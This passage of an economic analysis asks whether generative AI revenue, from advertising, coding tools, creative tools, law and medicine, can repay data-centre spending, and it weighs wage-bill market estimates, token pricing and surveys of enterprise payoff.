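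There is good reason to expect more revenue from advertising, because someone who asks a chatbot which dishwasher to buy has told it their budget, the size of their kitchen and what was wrong with their last one. An advertiser will pay a lot to reach that person, but would probably otherwise have bought a search ad from Google. If the money only moves from Google to OpenAI, it helps OpenAI pay its bills, but the industry as a whole has no more money to cover the cost of data centres.

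AI companies have barely tried other ways to make money from people who won't subscribe. Of the 44 products on Andreessen Horowitz's web list that were built around AI from the start, 84% sell subscriptions, 14% carry advertising and 2% take a fee on purchases. Instinct, a start-up whose agent shops and books travel by text message, claims its users spend more than $1 billion a year through it. It doesn't take a cut yet, but a 5% fee, to pick an arbitrary rate, would earn it more than $50 million a year on that spending.

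### How Meta and Google earn from AI without selling it

Advertising supplies 97.6% of Meta's revenue and 73.2% of Alphabet's. Both companies sell most of their advertising space by auction, and AI can raise what advertisers bid.

Suppose a shop makes $20 on each coat it sells, and one in every 100 people who click on its advertisement buys a coat. A click is then worth 20 cents to the shop. If Meta uses AI to get better at choosing whom to show the advertisement to, and the share of clickers who buy a coat rises from 1% to 1.05%, a click is worth 21 cents. Rival shops can now afford to pay more as well, so they bid up the price of a click, and Meta collects most of the extra cent without anyone having bought an AI product.

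Generative AI can also make the advertisement. A shop that can't afford to film one can upload a photograph of a coat and get a short video. A larger advertiser can make fifty versions, test them with Meta's software, and keep paying to run the few that work.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that a new model for choosing advertisements had raised conversions, meaning purchases and other actions that advertisers want, by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook. In October 2025 he said Meta was selling $60 billion of advertising a year through its fully automated AI tools. In January 2026 the company said that sales of advertising made with its video-generation tools had reached a pace of $10 billion a year. Google has claimed that advertisers who turn on AI Max, its AI package for search advertising, typically get 14% more conversions at a similar cost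 per conversion.

The $60 billion is the least useful of these figures. It measures all the advertising that passed through the tools, and most of those advertisers would have bought advertising from Meta anyway. Meta also launched the tools in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they still rely heavily on older machine learning that predicts what each person will click on. Google's 14% has a different weakness. Advertisers choose whether to turn on AI Max, and those who expect to gain the most from it are the most likely to do so.

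Zuckerberg's conversion figures are better evidence, since Meta can give a new model to some users, withhold it from others and compare the results. Whether the gain counts as generative AI's depends partly on how the term is defined. Meta built the model with methods borrowed from large language models, but it predicts clicks rather than producing text or images. Such gains can also add up only so far across advertisers, because shoppers won't have 5% more money to spend if every shop's advertisements improve by 5%.

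A rough range is still possible. Meta's advertising revenue was about $228 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If the new model added 4%, halfway between the two reported gains, and advertisers raised their bids to match, it is worth about $9 billion a year. A stricter count would include only advertisements that AI helped to make. If the $10 billion of advertising made with the video tools is 10% higher than it would have been without them, the gain is about $1 billion.

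The difference matters because Meta is spending so much. It forecasts capital expenditure of about $140 billion for 2026, the midpoint of its range. On the same assumptions as before, Meta needs about $62 billion of revenue a year to pay for that. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $27 billion higher than a year earlier, a pace of $54 billion a year. If AI caused all of that growth, the year's spending would nearly pay for itself. If AI caused only $9 billion a year of it, and the rest came from more users, more advertisements per page and a growing economy, Meta has covered about 15% of what it needs.

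Meta's shareholders have little reason to care which kind of AI brings in the money, since the same chips run both. But a gain from the older kind is weak evidence of whether people want generative AI.

AI's effect on Google's advertising is even less clear. Clicks on Google's advertisements rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, but the AI-written answers it now puts above many search results could either keep people searching on Google or give them less reason to click. Measuring how much AI adds would require knowing how many searches Google would have lost to ChatGPT without those answers, which even Google can't test.

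## How large each market could become

Generative AI doesn't yet earn enough outside coding to repay the cost of the data centres, so whether it eventually will depends largely on how much those other markets can grow. Forecasters estimate the size of a market in three main ways: by what buyers already spend on similar software, by the wages of the people who do the work, or by what people would buy if the work became cheaper. These methods can give estimates for the same profession that differ more than tenfold.

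About 754,500 American lawyers, for example, work as employees, earning $185,840 a year on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). If each bought a $100-a-month subscription, sellers would take in about $900 million a year. If sellers instead collected 10% of the lawyers' combined pay of $140 billion, they would take in $14 billion. If AI made simple legal help so cheap that 20 million households each spent $50 a year on advice they now go without, that would bring in another $1 billion.

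### What companies already spend on software

Estimates based on existing spending are usually the lowest. IDC's *The Aggregate Number Is Lying to You* (2026) puts the worldwide market for enterprise applications, the programs that companies use for tasks such as accounts, payroll and sales, at nearly $700 billion. Judging by the results of 60 listed software companies, the market grew 11.5% in 2024, 12.1% in 2025 and about 13% in the first half of 2026. IDC considers the added revenue substantial, but not the turning point that AI's promoters had promised.

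If growth stays at 13%, the market will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2030. Even if AI companies took all of it, they would fall short of the $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion a year that continued building would require by then. The building can therefore pay off only if customers pay for AI as something more than office software.

A forecast can also reach a high figure by defining technology spending very broadly. Oxford Economics expects American businesses to spend $1.75 trillion on AI in 2030, or 22% of their technology spending, which implies a total of nearly $8 trillion. That total is almost three-quarters of what all American employees earned in 2025, so it must include far more than applications. The forecast therefore doesn't show that software budgets could cover that much AI spending.

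### From 30 million developers to $30 trillion

The best-known estimate for coding comes from Appenzeller and Li (2025) of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Cursor, in *The Trillion Dollar AI Software Development Stack*. They start with about 30 million developers worldwide and assume that each produces $100,000 of economic value a year, or $3 trillion in total. They estimate that a simple coding assistant makes a developer about 20% more productive, which would be worth $600 billion a year. They think the best use of AI at least doubles a developer's output, which would add another $3 trillion, about the GDP of France.

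The inputs are uncertain. Published counts of developers range from 27 million to 47 million, the 20% comes from conversations with companies, and the doubling is based on what Appenzeller and Li call anecdotal evidence. They also say that $100,000 may be slightly high as a world average. In the United States, 1.7 million employed developers earn $250 billion a year. If, for illustration, the other 28 million or so earned $30,000 each, the world's developers would earn about $1.1 trillion, not $3 trillion.

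A bigger problem is that the $3 trillion measures the gain to the whole economy, and AI companies will receive only part of it. Appenzeller and Li's estimate of what a heavy user costs is a better guide to revenue. At October 2025 prices, sending a large body of code to an expensive model cost about $2.50 per request. Three requests an hour, seven hours a day, 200 days a year, come to roughly $10,000. If all 30 million developers spent that much, coding would bring in $300 billion a year, a tenth of the $3 trillion. Many would spend less, because in many regions $10,000 is more than a junior developer earns.

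If every developer spent $10,000 a year on AI, the market would be $300 billion, and if a third did, it would be $100 billion. Businesses already spend an estimated $62 billion to $83 billion a year on AI for coding, including their direct payments for models. Either the coding market is closer to its maximum size than its growth suggests, or $10,000 per developer is too low now that agents can work through the night. The second explanation seems more likely to me, but neither $100 billion nor $300 billion would support construction up to 2030 without other buyers.

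Anthropic's own figure is much larger. In August 2026, before its prospectus was public, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was likely to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026) notes that this is roughly the GDP of the United States and a quarter of the world's. SpaceX claimed a potential market of $28.5 trillion before its own share sale, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*, and the claim has not kept its share price up.

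Anthropic reportedly estimated its potential market at $30 trillion by counting the value of work such as law, accounting, engineering and back-office tasks, instead of software sales. Vested Finance's *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* calls this figure "closer to a payroll than a market". It is about twelve times the combined sales of the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares.

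American wages give some idea of how much work that is. The 155 million employees in the Bureau of Labor Statistics data earned about $10.8 trillion in 2025. If wages elsewhere are in proportion to GDP, the world's employees earn about $43 trillion. Anthropic's figure of $30 trillion is about 70% of that, so it would have to include a lot of physical work, such as cooking, driving and lifting. The size of the market depends almost entirely on the percentage applied to that figure, since 1% is $300 billion and 10% is $3 trillion.

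### The same share of different wage bills

If AI does a fifth of the work at half the cost, sellers collect 10% of the wage bill. At a quarter of the cost they collect 5%, and at a tenth they collect 2%. The table applies these rates to American employees in May 2025:

| Occupations | Wage bill | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $250 billion | $5.0 billion | $12.5 billion | $25 billion |
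| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | $163 billion | $3.3 billion | $8.2 billion | $16 billion |
| Lawyers | $140 billion | $2.8 billion | $7.0 billion | $14 billion |
| Health practitioners and technicians | $1,068 billion | $21.4 billion | $53.4 billion | $107 billion |
| Health support workers | $322 billion | $6.4 billion | $16.1 billion | $32 billion |
| Office and administrative support | $915 billion | $18.3 billion | $45.8 billion | $92 billion |
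| Total | $2.86 trillion | $57.2 billion | $143.0 billion | $286 billion |

The optimists' best argument about market size is that the five groups outside coding earn more than ten times as much as software developers, so AI could do far less well among them and still bring in more in total. Almost all of that potential is in offices and hospitals. Even at 10%, the arts and media would bring in only $16 billion a year.

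Assuming again that wages in other countries are proportional to GDP, the six groups earn about $11.4 trillion worldwide, and 10% of that is $1.1 trillion. To reach $1.5 trillion, AI companies would have to collect 13% of those wages, or also sell to managers, accountants, teachers and sales staff, whom the table leaves out.

Current AI spending as a share of wages shows which rates are realistic. Businesses pay $34 billion a year for coding tools, equal to 14% of American developers' wages. Spending on creative tools equals 2% to 4% of arts and media wages, spending on legal tools a little over 1% of lawyers' wages, and spending on healthcare AI about 0.3% of health workers' wages. These rates are all too high because they compare worldwide spending with American wages, but their order is probably right. Spending on creative tools is already a larger share of wages than spending on legal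 or medical tools, so market size, rather than slow adoption, may be the main limit on their revenue.

If the five other groups matched coding's 14%, they would bring in about $355 billion a year, enough to repay the cost of the 2026 data centres. If only about half of the spending on coding tools is American, the right rate would be half that, and the five groups would bring in $177 billion.

However, much of the work in the table cannot be done by a chatbot. Registered nurses earn $343 billion, nearly a third of the practitioners' total, and most of them work in hospitals. Home health and personal care aides earn almost half of the health support total, largely for helping people wash, dress and eat.

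The arts category is also broader than its name suggests, since it includes $19 billion in wages for athletes, coaches and referees, as well as the wages of florists and window dressers. Graphic designers, animators, video editors, photographers, composers, fine artists and writers together earn about $27 billion, and 10% of that is only $2.7 billion. The data exclude the self-employed, which is why they show just 11,220 fine artists nationwide. Freelancers do buy AI tools, but those who work alone have no payroll to cut.

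### Creative industries sell a lot, but their toolmakers don't

Sales of finished music and video are far larger than the wages of the people who make them, and they make creative AI look like a huge opportunity. The most detailed forecast is PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024). The consultancy wrote it for CISAC, an international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for creators. It estimated how much each market would earn in 2028 and what share would come from work made entirely by AI:

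| Market | Revenue in 2023 | Forecast for 2028 | AI's share in 2028 | Value of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music streaming | €36 billion | €55 billion | 20% | €10 billion |
| New AI music services | under €0.1 billion | €1.4 billion | 100% | €1.4 billion |
| Music for films, shops and advertisers | €5 billion | €7.8 billion | 57% | €4.5 billion |
| Television | €327 billion | €298 billion | 4% | €11 billion |
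| Subscription video | €107 billion | €161 billion | 2% | €3 billion |
| Video paid for by advertising, such as YouTube | €37 billion | €60 billion | 8% | €4.5 billion |
| Social media | €186 billion | €230 billion | 13% | €30 billion |
| Total | about €698 billion | about €813 billion | | about €64 billion |

The €36 billion for streaming is what listeners pay, so it is higher than the $29.6 billion record companies earned from all recorded music in 2024. The audiovisual figures leave out video games.

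CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024) forecasts that the companies selling AI tools would receive only €9 billion of the €64 billion, with €4 billion from music and €5 billion from video. Most of the rest would go to the businesses that distribute the work, such as Meta, YouTube and Spotify. For example, when someone uses AI to make a clip for Instagram, Meta sells the advertising beside it, and the toolmaker gets a subscription fee at most.

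Existing software in these fields is a small business too. PMP Strategy put worldwide sales of professional music software at €2.3 billion in 2023 and video software at €1.4 billion. Design software is a bigger business. Adobe alone has recurring revenue of $27.5 billion, though some of that comes from document and marketing products.

PMP Strategy's estimate for consumer music tools shows how much of the forecast is guesswork. It assumes that four services will each have 60 million users in 2028 and that 10% of those users will pay €60 a year, for a total of €1.4 billion. Suno had 2 million subscribers in February 2026, a third of the number PMP Strategy expects each service to have in 2028, but they paid about $150 a year. The firm seems to have expected too many customers and too low a price.

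PMP Strategy's forecast for listening looks much too high so far. The firm expected AI music to supply about 5% of streaming revenue in 2025, but on Deezer AI music still accounts for only 1–3% of streams, many of them fraudulent. It had assumed that streaming services would add AI tracks to mood and background playlists, partly to save on royalties, but Deezer leaves them out.

Video tools are roughly on track to meet their 2028 revenue forecast. If their revenue grew steadily towards it, they would earn about €1.5 billion in 2026, and Higgsfield, Kling and HeyGen already earn a combined $1.7 billion a year. Music tools would need to earn about €1 billion in 2026 on the same basis, and Suno's last published figure was $300 million.

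Even if the forecast is correct, AI music would bring the owners of data centres little of the revenue they need. PMP Strategy expects only €1.4 billion of AI music's streaming revenue in 2028 to be new, while the other €10 billion replaces payments for music made by people. CISAC has reason to stress such losses, because it wants governments to make AI companies pay for licences. But the €9 billion it forecasts for the tools is also less than 3% of the yearly revenue that the 2026 data centres need.

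### Whose budget pays for AI

People who size markets by wages expect employers to pay for AI with money they now spend on staff. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS* (2026) states this view most strongly. PitchBook expects "service as software", where customers pay for finished work, to replace software as a service (SaaS), where they rent a program by subscription. A company would buy completed accounts instead of renting an accounting program for its bookkeeper, and its software budget would merge with payroll.

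Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr and invests in software start-ups, already acts on this idea. Among companies that sell agents, he backs only those that can win money from outside software budgets, and he looks for contracts at least twice as large as those of older competitors. SaaStr now has three employees and more than 20 agents, and Lemkin says it paid for the agents by not replacing people who left.

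By Menlo Ventures' figures, customers attribute 55% of the past year's additional AI spending, or about $77 billion, to new budgets and 22%, or $31 billion, to software budgets. That leaves $32 billion for labour and everything else. Even if all of that came from wages, it would equal only about 3.5% of what American office support staff earn.

Some of the money in the new budgets might otherwise have gone to wages. If a company cancelled plans to hire ten people and set up an AI budget instead, its managers could truthfully call that budget new. The survey shows where the money came from on paper, but not how the company would otherwise have used it. Lemkin counts only the 22% as competition with existing software and treats the other 78% as the larger opportunity. That is reasonable for a start-up choosing a market, but it doesn't show that employers are ready to move payroll money to AI.

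AI has taken little revenue from ordinary software so far. Menlo estimates, according to SaaStr, that AI cut the growth of subscription applications from about 13% to 11%, or by roughly $12 billion in a market of more than $600 billion. IDC found that growth rose slightly over the same period, perhaps because it counts different companies or includes their AI products. The effect is small compared with the revenue needed to justify the investment in AI.

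### Why a wage bill is not a market

An employer can't spend the same money on both an employee's salary and AI. Employed American physicians, not counting surgeons, earn about $209 billion a year. If they spend an hour on documentation for every five hours of care, a sixth of their pay, or $35 billion, goes to paperwork. An AI scribe that halved the paperwork would save time worth about $17 billion. But hospitals would still pay the doctors' full salaries, so they would have no extra cash unless the doctors saw more patients or fewer of them quit. Health systems spent $600 million on AI scribes in 2025.

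Competition would cut the price of AI even where it replaces a worker completely. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year for work that an agent can do with $2,000 of computing. One seller might charge $25,000. A rival with a similar agent could charge $15,000 and still make a large profit, and a third could charge $8,000, leaving the customer with most of the saving.

Despite the trillion-dollar figure in their title, Appenzeller and Li expect prices to fall. They attribute talk of replacing developers partly to "aggressive marketing" that tries to price software against the cost of labour. Such pricing can work in a young market, they write, but prices eventually fall towards what the product costs to supply. If the price of AI work drops from half of the old wage to a tenth, sellers who do a fifth of the work collect 2% of the old wage bill instead of 10%, and would have to do all of the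 work to collect 10% again.

AI can shrink a market by making the work cheaper. PMP Strategy expects this in dubbing, subtitling, screenwriting and low-budget television, where producers want AI mainly to cut costs. It forecasts that by 2028 film and television translators will lose €1.3 billion a year in fees, while AI dubbing and subtitling tools will earn €0.9 billion. Some of that revenue will come from social media clips that nobody would have paid a translator to subtitle.

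The reply is that people buy more when prices fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise for each 1% fall in price. With a constant elasticity *e*, total revenue changes by this factor:

(new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

If the price of some kind of work falls by 80%, the outcome depends heavily on *e*:

| Elasticity | Amount bought | Total revenue |
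|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as much | falls by 55% |
| 1 | 5 times as much | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as much | rises to 2.2 times |

Demand for AI has so far grown more than enough to make up for the fall in token prices. Menlo Ventures reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, token use has grown 37-fold among agents and fivefold among people since February 2026. But the models also became much better in that time, so the growth isn't due to lower prices alone.

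Software shows some signs of the same pattern. Appenzeller and Li found that the companies most skilled with AI tended to hire more developers, because cheaper programming made more projects worthwhile. Their evidence was limited, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also projects 10% more jobs for developers and testers between 2025 and 2035. If that is right, employers will pay for AI on top of developers' wages, and the wage bill won't limit how much AI can earn from coding.

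For other work, how much more customers buy when the price falls will probably vary by task. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however cheap they become, but it might check every supplier contract for errors if each check cost $5 instead of $500. The sellers would earn as much as before only if the company checked a hundred times as many contracts. An estimate of market size that assumes work will become cheaper should therefore specify what extra work customers will buy, and few of the trillion-dollar estimates do.

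## Why coding earns more, and whether other work will follow

When an agent lowers the cost of changing a program, programmers ask for more changes, more tests and more attempts, and their employers pay for each one. Few other AI customers have increased their use in this way yet, which explains much of the gap in earnings between coding tools and other AI products.

### Users, payers and spending

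The revenue of any AI product breaks down like this:

users × share who pay × work done per payer × price of that work

Together, the last two factors give what each payer spends, which is easier to measure than either factor alone. For coding, Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' spending, reports that the average developer in its data used $248 of AI in May 2026, or about $3,000 a year. At that rate, the $34 billion that businesses pay for coding tools would come from about 11.4 million developers. The world has roughly 30 million developers, and Dubach cites surveys in which 90% and 93% of developers used AI tools.

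The video generator Kling makes a good comparison, because enough is known about its subscriptions to fill in the same factors:

| | Coding tools | Kling subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 27 million | 100 million |
| Share who pay, or whose employer pays | 42% | 1.7% |
| Yearly spending per payer | $3,000 | $120 |
| Yearly revenue | $34 billion | $200 million |

Kling has almost four times as many users as coding tools but less than 1% of their revenue. Coding users are about 25 times as likely to pay, and those who pay spend about 25 times as much. These numbers are rough because Kling's users include everyone who has ever tried it, the $120 per paying Kling user is an assumption, and Jellyfish's customers may spend more than most companies. But if the average paying developer spends less than $3,000, more developers must be paying to produce the same revenue, so the overall gap stays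 the same.

A developer's employer buys the coding tool, while most people who make videos for fun would have to pay for a tool themselves. The difference in spending is harder to explain.

### A developer and a musician

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens written by its Opus models and $5 per million tokens they read for the first time, according to Jellyfish. Storing text for reuse cost $6.25 per million tokens, and rereading it cost 50 cents per million. In Jellyfish's example, an agent stores 40,000 tokens of instructions and background on its first turn and rereads them on each later turn. On every turn it also reads 10,000 new tokens and writes 15,000. The first turn costs 67.5 cents and each later one costs 44.5 cents.

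If a developer keeps two such agents busy for seven hours a day, and each takes a turn every three minutes, each agent takes 140 turns a day and costs about $62.50. Together they cost about $125 a day, or $2,500 over a month of 20 working days.

A musician on Suno's Pro plan pays $10 a month for about 500 songs, or two cents each. To match the developer's $2,500 monthly bill at that price, the musician would have to make 125,000 songs. At three minutes each, those would take 6,250 hours to play, and a month has about 730. If the developer doubles the agents' work, the bill rises to $5,000, but a musician who goes from 200 songs to 400 still pays $10 because the plan covers both amounts.

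This developer is a heavy user, but such developers exist. In Jellyfish's data, 1% of users spent more than $2,452 in May, and the heaviest user has in some months spent more than the $12,500 a junior American developer earns in a month. According to a Gartner analyst cited in *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028* (Constantin, 2026), companies that used to pay $100 a month or less for each developer now pay $2,000 and sometimes $5,000. ICONIQ's *State of AI 2026* describes the most extreme case, a start-up whose top engineers use up to $8,000 of tokens a day. Their managers have to deliver three to five times the usual productivity in return.

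The typical developer is much closer to the musician in cost. At a typical company in Jellyfish's data, the median user cost $81 in May, eight times the price of Suno Pro. But the median user had cost about $5 ten months earlier.

### What makes coding different

Menlo Ventures thinks AI spending concentrates where agents have an environment they can act in, workflows they can learn and results they can verify. Coding offers all three. An agent asked to fix a payment form can edit the program, run its tests, read the error message and try again. If it fails ten times and passes on the eleventh, the employer pays for eleven attempts, but nobody has to look at the first ten. An agent writing a song can't run a test for whether the chorus is moving, so a person has to listen to every version.

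These attempts are expensive because an agent usually rereads much of the existing program before each edit. In Jellyfish's data, such rereading accounts for 96% of all tokens. Gartner (2026) estimated in March that an agent needs five to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

The change is recent. Menlo reports that agent traffic on the model service OpenRouter tripled in the week after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and overtook human traffic in early February. Agents there now use 130.9 trillion tokens a week. At 70 cents per million tokens, the average price that 岳 reports for closed models, that would cost about $4.8 billion a year, less than 3% of what businesses spend on AI. OpenRouter is therefore a small sample, and the developers who use it may rely on agents more than most companies do. The figures also don't separate coding agents from others.

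Tests matter partly because they save human attention. Jellyfish found that 84% of users never run more than two agents at a time. In the longest sessions, agents that people rarely interrupted produced about eleven times as much new code as agents they interrupted often. Some of that difference must come from the tasks, since people interrupt agents more when the work is hard. More code also isn't always better. But a developer who had to check every line could not use agents enough to run up a $2,500 bill.

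Developers' high pay also makes spending on AI easier to justify. American developers earn about $147,000 a year on average, so the average AI cost of $3,000 a year pays for itself if it makes them about 2% more productive. The size of the actual gain is disputed. Tan (2026), in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI*, reports that Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio companies put the gain for their best engineers at 10 to 20 times. Dubach counts six research efforts that put the gain for a whole organisation at about 10% at most. A 10% gain would be worth $14,700 a year for an American developer, which is nearly five times the average cost but less than the $30,000 a year that the developer with two agents spends. In a country where developers earn $30,000, the same gain would be worth $3,000, just enough to cover the average cost.

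Tan adds that engineers like to try new tools and can often adopt one without waiting for colleagues to change how they work. That probably explains why coding came first better than it explains why coding earns so much, since many artists also tried image generators early.

Other proposed causes explain less of coding's lead. Pictures and songs are also digital, and models can learn from huge amounts of them online, just as they can with code. Copyright holds creative tools back, as Suno's lawsuits and download limits show, but it didn't stop Higgsfield from reaching $1 billion of annualized revenue. The biggest limit on creative tools is that a person has to judge each result.

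### The same causes in law, medicine and customer service

If these causes are right, they should also explain how well AI sells in other professions. The table compares coding with customer service, law and the medical scribes that draft doctors' notes:

| | Coding | Customer service | Law | Medical scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can software check the result? | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
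| Is the work already digital text? | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No, it starts as speech |
| Does one worker need many tokens? | Yes | Fewer | Sometimes | No |
| Are the workers well paid? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Customer service has grown fastest of the three, at 4.3 times in a year, even though its workers are poorly paid and seldom choose their own tools. Tan explains that most requests have a narrow aim, such as a refund, and that agents can follow the detailed rules companies have already written to train new staff. Managers count how many cases get resolved, so they can compare an agent with a person. When the agent can't resolve a request, it passes the customer to a human. Measurable results therefore seem to matter more than high wages or enthusiasm for technology.

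PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Enterprise SaaS VC Trends* (2026) reports that prices for support software are shifting towards a fee for each resolved conversation. Sellers on those terms earn nothing from failed attempts, and their revenue is limited by the number of complaints their customers receive. Sellers of coding tokens are paid for every attempt, including those that fail.

Lawyers are well paid and work with text, but a contract can't be tested by running it, as code can. On legal tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of models against human experts, the best models still lost more often than they won when Tan wrote in April. Yet Harvey, a legal AI company, had reached about $200 million in recurring revenue within three years of its founding. So AI can sell without an automatic test if it saves an expensive expert time. But the expert still has to read each draft, which limits how many drafts a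 firm will buy. The best hope for growth is in firms that can take on more cases. Tan gives the example of Eve, which has more than 450 customers and sells software that helps plaintiffs' lawyers take on more cases.

An AI medical scribe can be a successful product while using very little computing. A 15-minute consultation contains roughly 3,000 tokens of speech, and the note might take another 1,000. At the Opus prices above, that costs four cents. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would use 80 cents of tokens, compared with $125 for the developer with two agents. Transcription costs extra, and the hospital presumably pays the scribe's seller many times this amount, but most of the difference isn't spent on data centres.

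The work most likely to follow coding is therefore work where software can check the result and a better result is worth many attempts. Parts of accounting look promising, because accounts have to balance. Tan reports that models' scores on GDPval's accounting and auditing tasks rose by nearly 20% in four months. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that sell such AI products, and high scores don't guarantee sales, but models are at least becoming good enough to be worth trying for this work.

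### Are buyers outside technology gaining?

Whether these markets keep growing depends on what customers get for their money. The largest American companies outside technology don't seem to have earned much from AI yet. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, looked in August at the profit margins of the S&P 493, the companies in the S&P 500 other than the seven technology giants, and found no sign of a gain from AI. Margins had stayed near 6% for makers of household staples and near 8% for sellers of less essential goods. In health care, they had halved since 2015. Slok thinks the few real improvements look like an ordinary economic recovery.

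Profit margins are a poor measure of whether AI saves companies money. Imagine a retailer with sales of $10 billion and a margin of 8%. If it spends $20 million on AI and saves $50 million, its margin rises to 8.3%, a change that a mild winter could hide. If its rivals save the same amount, competition may force them all to cut prices, passing the savings on to shoppers. The fall in health care margins also began long before generative AI. Slok's charts therefore show that buyers have no large new profits to pay for much more AI, but not that AI fails to work.

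In an earlier note, Slok (2026) listed health care and legal services among the sectors where he expects the gains to come slowly. Tan calls the same two sectors unusually eager to adopt AI. Slok and Tan can both be right, because a hospital can buy an AI scribe in a few months and still take years to rearrange its clinics so that the time saved brings in money.

Surveys find the same gap between use and profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the yearly survey that the consultancy McKinsey published in August, found that the share of respondents whose organisations used AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%. But only 37% reported that AI had added anything to operating profit, about the same as the year before. Just 6% said that their organisations got at least 5% of operating profit from AI and that its effect was significant, also no improvement. Yet 80% said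 that AI made them personally more productive.

People judge their own productivity poorly, so the 80% figure may be too high. Even if it is accurate, saving time doesn't automatically increase profit. McKinsey sells advice on closing the gap between time saved and profit, so it benefits from finding one, but it would benefit even more from showing that its clients had closed it.

Many AI pilots don't reach regular use. Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* surveyed 150 senior people who buy AI for large companies. In the past year, 83% of their companies had put fewer than half of their AI pilots into regular use, and more than a third had put in fewer than a quarter. The main obstacles were connecting the AI to existing systems, meeting security and legal requirements, and showing that it was worth the money, while "Didn't work as promised" ranked sixth.

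Madrona, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, blames failed pilots more on the buyer's bureaucracy than on the product. The two causes overlap more than it suggests, because a product that can't connect to a company's records doesn't work for that company, even if it did well in a demonstration. Companies should also expect some pilots to fail, since they run them to find out at low cost whether a product works. The failures don't seem to have discouraged Madrona's respondents, 74% of whom plan to raise their AI budgets.

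Another venture firm, Battery Ventures, surveyed 100 technology leaders (Goering, Witte and Elsner, 2026, *Survey Says*). Only 16% reported a positive return on more than half of their AI projects. But 94% said their organisations had no consistent way to measure such returns, so many of these answers must be guesses.

### How to tell delay from failure

Optimists such as Vellante reply that computers also took years to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity figures. American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s, after companies had reorganised their work around computers and networks.

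That precedent offers investors little reassurance. The recovery came about eight years after Solow's remark, but AI chips may last six years or fewer, so a payoff in 2034 would do little for the owner of chips bought in 2026. Some companies also failed to make money from computers for reasons that more time would not have fixed, and the comparison can't show whether AI only needs more time.

Comparing early adopters with their rivals is a better test than looking at national averages. Suppose two insurers sell similar policies, and one gave its claims work to AI in 2025. If by 2028 it handles claims for much less than its rival, other firms can copy it, and low profits elsewhere probably reflect slow adoption. If its costs are no lower, or it has gone back to handling claims by hand, more time is unlikely to raise those profits.

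Existing surveys could also show the difference. Companies that have connected one AI product to their records and passed one security review should find the next pilot easier, so Madrona's conversion rates should rise. The share of McKinsey's respondents who see a profit should begin to rise a year or two after the share using AI at scale does. If the conversion rates and the share seeing a profit are both still flat in 2028, when the first large deployments will be several years old, failure will be the better explanation.

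Renewals would give the earliest warning that buyers don't find AI useful. Madrona found that 77% of companies reconsider their AI suppliers at least every six months. A buyer who reviews a product four times and keeps paying more for it probably finds it useful, even if the company's accountants can't identify exactly why.

### Is coding revenue itself secure?

Whether other work will follow matters more if coding revenue could shrink. Gartner (2026) predicted in June that by 2028 AI coding would cost more than the average developer's salary, because developers would use more tokens and sellers were replacing flat subscriptions with usage-based pricing. It warned that costs can rise faster than productivity.

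The prediction is bold but not absurd. An American developer earns about $12,250 a month, 49 times the average monthly AI spending of $248 in Jellyfish's data. The median user's spending at a typical company had grown 16-fold in ten months, but it started at only $5, and such growth is much harder from $248.

Gartner meant this as a warning to employers, but data centre owners would benefit. If AI cost as much as the world's developers earn, estimated earlier at around $1.1 trillion, coding alone would bring in most of the $1.5 trillion that the industry may need in 2030. But employers would then pay twice as much for each developer and need about twice the output to break even, so most would probably start economising long before costs reached that level.

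Gartner advises companies to cut their AI bills by limiting tokens and sending simple tasks to smaller models. Open models could save even more. 岳 reports that they cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, against 70 cents for closed ones. At those prices, a company that moved half of its tokens from closed to open models would cut its bill by 41%. Some companies have started to switch, and open models' share of the tokens used by American businesses rose from 11% to 19% in a year. But their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, so the leading laboratories have kept almost all of the money so far.

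AI bills can rise even as tokens get cheaper, because agents can use many more tokens than chatbots. Gartner expects the cost of running a very large model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. After a 90% drop, a task would cost half as much as it did with a chatbot in 2025 if an agent used five times as many tokens, but three times as much if it used 30 times as many. Gartner (2026) evidently expects token use to grow faster than token costs fall, since it forecast in August that the computing cost of each job done by agents would rise more than fivefold through 2028.

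Sellers can also raise the effective price without changing the advertised price per token. Jellyfish found that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 split the same text into more tokens than Opus 4.6 did. As a result, heavy users paid about 15% more and light users about 21% more.

Some of today's AI use is wasteful. According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Amazon employees had reportedly set agents to work on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial ranking of AI use, which Amazon closed in May. In new guidance, which *Fortune* reported on in October, Amazon tells its engineers that if AI doesn't help with their work, "that is a finding, not a failing", and calls token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity.

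In the same memo, Amazon encourages AI use and asks managers to find out why some people use so little, so it isn't telling its engineers to use less across the board. But its advice against using tokens for their own sake is more credible than the same advice from a seller of cost controls, because Amazon earns money when other companies use more computing.

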